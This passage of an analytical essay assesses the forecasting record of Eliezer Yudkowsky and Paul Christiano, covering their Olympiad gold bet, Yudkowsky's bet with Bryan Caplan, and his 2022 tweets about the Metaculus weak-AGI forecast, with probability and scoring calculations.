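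Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that Christiano had won one dispute, which concerned EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. In early November 2021, Yudkowsky said that the reported leap, if real, looked like "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Christiano doubted that the leap was large or that DeepMind had tried hard on that problem. An outside estimate put the efficiency gain at about fourfold, in line with earlier progress, and DeepMind published similar results within days. Yudkowsky wrote, in effect, that Christiano "won a Bayes point", and partly blamed himself for rushing in with exciting news.

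### The Olympiad bet

The only bet made was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which high-school students attempt six very hard problems. In the November comments, Yudkowsky said he might be more optimistic than Christiano about AI proving theorems, and that he would not be surprised if AI mastered the Olympiad in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1 percent, and soon gave less than 4 percent by the end of 2025. Barnett, the Metaculus user who had proposed fixes to the site's AGI question, pointed out that Metaculus put the chance at about 8 percent by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%".

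Christiano then looked through past exams. A gold medal usually takes five correct solutions, but four had been enough in more years than he remembered, so he raised his figure to 8 percent. The Metaculus forecast was also 8 percent, but its question was slightly stricter because it required the developers to release their program publicly before the exam. Yudkowsky and Christiano both dropped that condition.

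Under the final terms, Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the exam could earn a gold medal at any Olympiad from 2022 through 2025. He put the probability at 16 percent or more, and Christiano put it at 8 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as problem 6, or problem 3 for certain combinations of subjects. He thought an AI good enough for gold would have only about a 20 percent chance of solving all six problems. They staked no money. In a February 2022 post restating the bet, Christiano said a win would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit.

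In 2024, DeepMind's programs scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, and needed up to three days for some problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35, that year's gold cutoff, earned within the contest's time limits. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Yudkowsky won the bet, which had no money at stake.

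Christiano's side forecasts were correct. Both systems solved five problems and failed on problem 6. DeepMind's programs had solved problem 6 in 2024, but the combination of subjects on that year's exam made problem 3 count as the hardest, and they did not solve it.

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result favors Yudkowsky's forecast by 2 to 1, which is one bit of evidence. Under the logarithmic rule, Yudkowsky scores −1.83 and Christiano −2.53. Had no AI won gold, the result would have favored Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1, because both men expected that outcome. It would take about eight such failures to offset one gold. Christiano had made a similar calculation during the negotiation and wanted a batch of bets for this reason.

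He had also said beforehand that a gold medal was a noisy test because the exam's difficulty varies from year to year. The cutoff for gold varies too, and in 2025 the two systems scored exactly at the cutoff. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so there was hardly any trend to extend, and even a large jump would not have contradicted his gradualism. But in the February post he said that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to 50 percent. That multiplies the odds by 2.3, which is a large change to base on a noisy result.

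The bet is still the clearest evidence in the dispute. Yudkowsky gave a probability for a clear question years in advance, and his forecast was more accurate than Christiano's. But if 16 percent was close to his real belief, he too thought that AI would probably fail.

### The Caplan bet and the timelines

Yudkowsky already had a longer bet running with the economist Bryan Caplan. In 2017 Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. During the 2021 negotiation, Cotra understood Yudkowsky to be giving more than a two-thirds chance of doom by 2030, but Bensinger later added a note to the log calling this a misunderstanding. Even if the $100 earned nothing above inflation, Yudkowsky would break even at a 50 percent chance of doom. If he could earn 5 percent a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about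 $189 by 2030, and he would break even at about 6 percent. The bet therefore shows that he took an early catastrophe seriously, but not how likely he thought it was.

In 2021, Christiano thought Yudkowsky's timelines were "generally too short", and he listed timelines among the subjects he expected to forecast better than Yudkowsky. In February 2022 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at about 25 percent. But at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to the Forbes Australia report "Sock puppets". Those three years end shortly before Caplan's deadline.

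Christiano has clearly moved toward the earlier dates he once criticized, and Yudkowsky deserves some credit for that. It's impossible to calculate how much, because Yudkowsky had declined to give dates and Christiano gave no number for "high risk". The warning also doesn't settle their older disagreement, since a takeover by 2029 could still come after several years of fast, visible growth in AI.

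## The 2022 remarks about Metaculus forecasts

In the spring of 2022, a few months after the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky tweeted twice about other people's forecasts of when AGI will arrive, both times referring to the same Metaculus question. He suggested that the forecasts kept moving toward his own view, but he gave no date of his own. Much of the argument over the tweets depends on the details of the Metaculus question.

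### What the question asks

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for the date when a single AI system will be able to pass four tests. The system must:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for programs that judges mistake for a human;
- answer at least 90 percent of a hard set of Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big";
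- score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, working from pictures of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten past exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Under the terms that Our World in Data (2023) reproduced, the developers can either demonstrate the system or state credibly that it meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The answer is the date of the first public description of the system and its abilities, so it could be a date already past.

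The tests fall well short of AGI as Yudkowsky uses the term. Ryan Carey made a similar point in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, an April 2022 discussion thread. He warned that AI had already almost solved all four tasks, and that a system could pass them without being able to automate all human work.

### The two tweets

Metaculus reports the median of the combined forecast, which is the date by which the system is as likely as not to exist. This median had not been stable. Greg Colbourn noted in the same thread that it was 2032 in August 2020 and had moved as late as 2047 by October 2021.

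The Metaculus median was about 2042 around the start of April 2022, when three new systems appeared: OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which showed how to get more out of a language model by training it on more data. Later that month the median was about 2033, according to *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), a blog post that logged the forecast.

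Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found the size of the drop strange. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) he wrote that forecasters had cut the remaining time in half, from 20 years to 10, although he could think of four or five equally exciting results in the past decade. He wondered whether an extremely pessimistic post that Yudkowsky had published on LessWrong at the start of April had contributed. Many of the forecasters read LessWrong, and the debate there between Yudkowsky and Christiano had already moved one Metaculus forecast by a few percent. If the post caused part of the drop, the forecasters moved toward Yudkowsky's view partly because he had persuaded or frightened them, which makes their movement weaker evidence that he was right.

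Yudkowsky's first tweet appeared the same day as Alexander's post. He wrote that being a slightly better reasoner means watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that you jumped to six years earlier. He also wondered whether Metaculus users would do better to forecast "what this forecast will look like in 3 more years".

The tweet relies on a valid principle of probability, which is that a sound forecast will change as news arrives, but nobody should be able to tell beforehand which way it will move on average. If forecasters give AGI by 2035 a 40 percent chance today but expect next year's figure to average 50 percent, they already have reason to say 50 percent. Yudkowsky called this unpredictable movement a "random epistemic walk" and implied that the Metaculus forecast did not behave like one.

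On May 12, DeepMind announced Gato, a single neural network that could chat, describe images, play Atari games and control a robot arm. The Metaculus median fell by about five more years. Yudkowsky tweeted that people could have reached this conclusion without waiting for "an obvious whack on the head that would predictably arrive later". He added, "I didn't update off this."

In the comments under Jotto999's post, one of the forecasters on the question said Gato had been real news. The forecaster had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to build one system that handled both language and games. If that combination never became an exciting area of research, AI might be capable of passing the tests long before any system did. Gato combined those abilities, so the forecaster moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026. Another commenter sided with Yudkowsky, saying that Gato only put together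 components published over the previous few years.

The forecaster's explanation is good for this question, because someone who had long expected powerful AI could still have learned from Gato that a laboratory wanted to combine these skills. But it doesn't explain the larger drop in April, when none of the new systems played games. On that drop, Alexander's puzzlement supports Yudkowsky.

The question's history fits his tweet less well. In the twenty months before April 2022, the median moved 15 years later and then almost all the way back. That swing suggests the forecasters were overreacting, but its direction wasn't predictable. Anyone who bet in August 2020 on a steady move toward earlier dates would have been wrong for more than a year.

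The question was also only two years old, so Yudkowsky cannot have jumped ahead of it six years earlier. A commenter suggested, more sensibly, that he had accepted in 2016, after AlphaGo, that deep learning really works, and that Metaculus users accepted this only after seeing the systems of 2022. The dates and his January 2016 Facebook post fit this account. On this reading the tweet describes his general outlook, but it still does not include the date he had jumped to.

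### Why Yudkowsky gave no dates

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 mainly objected that Yudkowsky had mocked people who publish scored forecasts while keeping his own private, so nobody could compare them. If Yudkowsky thought he could do better, he could enter his probabilities on Metaculus.

Yudkowsky had explained his reluctance the previous December, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He feared that if he turned his intuitions into numbers, the "verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions". He also found that thinking about timelines was bad for mental health, and worried that other people would cope even worse than he did.

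Jotto999 answered the first reason by saying that Yudkowsky's stated probabilities would improve with practice, and asked how Yudkowsky could know whether his intuitions were good if he never tested them. The question is the stronger point. A person may well have useful intuitions that he expresses badly in numbers, but then nobody else can check them, and he has little basis for calling other people's numbers foolish.

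Jotto999 found the second reason hard to believe, because Yudkowsky had been telling people for years that they were doomed, often in frightening language. Jotto999 argued that someone who has detected an imminent danger to everyone should give a transparent and level-headed assessment of it. Yudkowsky's worry about mental health may be sincere, but it is a reason to say nothing about timelines. Tweeting that everyone else's date is too late is hardly more reassuring than naming a year.

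One commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that a prominent safety advocate can only lose by naming dates, because if he is right, everyone is dead, and if he is wrong, opponents will use the failed forecast to dismiss him as a crank. Another replied that people already associate Yudkowsky's name with AI doom, so vagueness does very little to protect him.

A more practical excuse was that Metaculus takes a lot of time because its scoring penalizes people who don't keep their forecasts current. This is a fair reason not to compete for a high rank, which Yudkowsky had already said he did not want to do, but entering a forecast once takes little effort. One user had forecasts on 1,114 questions and had never updated most of them. That user suggested a fairer measure for such cases, which compares a person's logarithmic score with the community's at the time of the forecast. Yudkowsky could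 have entered his probabilities once, on April 18, and the comparison would have been available once the question resolved.

Bensinger pointed out that Yudkowsky had given some indication of his view in December, when he wrote that his behavior implied a median well before 2050. Bensinger thought this justified a small shift in Yudkowsky's favor when Metaculus users later moved to earlier dates, but that Yudkowsky deserved little public credit because he had not said how much too late their forecast was. Even the small shift is doubtful for the weak-AGI question, because its median was already in the 2040s when Yudkowsky wrote and he was discussing a much more capable kind of AI.

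### The claim of a successful prediction

Yudkowsky replied to Jotto999 in the comments that his April tweet had responded to a drop of about five years in the Metaculus forecast, caused by evidence that had not changed his own view at all. He said that by asking what the forecast would look like in three years, he had implicitly predicted that it would shift again within that time. It then shifted by as much again within a month. He admitted that it was "not a good look" to have understated his position by so much, but he counted the tweet as "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one", and criticized Jotto999 for not mentioning it.

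The first objection was that the tweet contained a question. A commenter wrote that if the median had not moved for three years, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking, and more likely everyone would have forgotten the tweet. The rest of what Yudkowsky wrote made the direction reasonably clear, but he gave neither a probability nor a size for the move. The tweet therefore fails Jotto999's requirements for a scored forecast, and it is hard to say how much credit a success should get.

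Jotto999 added that Yudkowsky had treated the forecasters' new date as "the reality" and measured his position against it. The reality will be the date the question resolves, and forecasters can be wrong to move toward someone's view.

Another commenter argued that most Metaculus users would have made the same prediction. To show why, the commenter gave an 80 percent chance that the median on the site's separate question about full AGI would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85 percent chance that it would move at least five years later. Both shifts happened within months. The median was June 2036 in July 2022 and July 2043 in September, and it later moved back to March 2038.

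A calculation with invented figures shows how easily this happens. Suppose the median drifts at random, equally likely to move earlier or later, and its change over one year has a standard deviation of 4 years. Over three years, the standard deviation is 4 × √3, or about 6.9 years. The median then has about a 23.5 percent chance of ending the period at least 5 years earlier. Its chance of reaching that 5-year mark at some point during the period is double that, about 47 percent, because a path that reaches the mark is equally likely to finish on either side of it. With a one-year standard deviation of 8 years, which is nearer to the swings of 2020 to 2022, the chance of reaching the mark at some point rises to about 72 percent.

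If Yudkowsky had given the drop a 90 percent chance, it would have been about 1.9 times as likely under his prediction as under the first random model (0.90/0.47), but only 1.25 times as likely as under the second. A five-year drop in one month would be almost impossible in the first model. But real forecasts jump when a company announces something, and Yudkowsky had not predicted the speed of the drop in any case.

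This objection does not refute Yudkowsky's underlying complaint, because he was describing a drift and the calculation assumes there is none. If an observer with the same information could foresee that the median would move two years earlier each year on average, the forecasters would be making a mistake, even if the median also fluctuated widely. This rule against predictable movement is exact for probabilities but only approximate for median dates. Two drops in a row are not enough to distinguish such a drift from ordinary volatility, especially after a long rise.

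The commenter with the two predictions agreed that Metaculus medians sometimes move in predictable ways, and attributed this to a lack of attention. Almost all the forecasters were unpaid, the site had thousands of questions, and only 601 people had earned more than 1,000 points, a total that took little work to reach. Finding an error in one neglected forecast therefore does not show that someone is a better forecaster than the people who made it. The commenter thought that winning one of the site's prize tournaments would be much better evidence.

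### The forecast since 2022

The Decoder reported in July 2023 that the median had reached January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020. It then began to move later again.

| When | Median date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| October 2021 | 2047 | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
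| April 2022 | About 2033 | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
| December 2022 | October 30, 2027 | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | December 11, 2026 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 3, 2027 | Metaculus |

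The question was still open in autumn 2026. In the latest forecast, users gave a 25 percent chance to dates before September 23, 2026, and another 25 percent to dates after November 1, 2029.

Yudkowsky's April tweet looks right, judged by what it claimed. In April 2025 the median was around early 2027, about six years earlier than when he wrote it. But nearly all of that change had happened by the end of 2022, so anyone who concluded from the two drops that the forecast would keep falling would have predicted badly. In March 2023, commenters on the LessWrong post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* tried fitting straight lines to the median. One of them, Gabe M, used only the forecasts since the start of 2022 and found that the median was moving 16 years earlier per year, which put the arrival of weak AGI on October 31, 2023.

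The median moved about 29 months later in the 35 months between July 2023 and June 2026. This is not necessarily an error, because each month without a qualifying system rules out the earliest dates. A forecaster who always thinks the event is about two years away will therefore report a later date every month.

The remaining obstacle seems to be the one that the forecaster had worried about before Gato. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said in February 2026 that AI had passed three of the four tests, leaving only the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. He credited the three successes to three different models, and the question requires one system to pass everything, but language and school mathematics are no longer the hard part. The date may therefore depend largely on whether anyone tries to get a leading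 model to learn the game under the stated conditions.

Forecasts on other questions give Yudkowsky better support. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly every group had expected slower progress, superforecasters most of all. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, and AI reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow,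 in September 2026.

Yudkowsky's first tweet described this tendency for errors to run in the same direction across many questions, and he deserves some credit for noticing it in 2022. The weak-AGI forecast is a poor example of it, though. By December 2022, after the updates he ridiculed, the forecasters had reached a date of October 2027, which will prove very accurate if the question resolves near the current median. Yudkowsky gave no date for this question, so nobody can tell whether his would have been closer.
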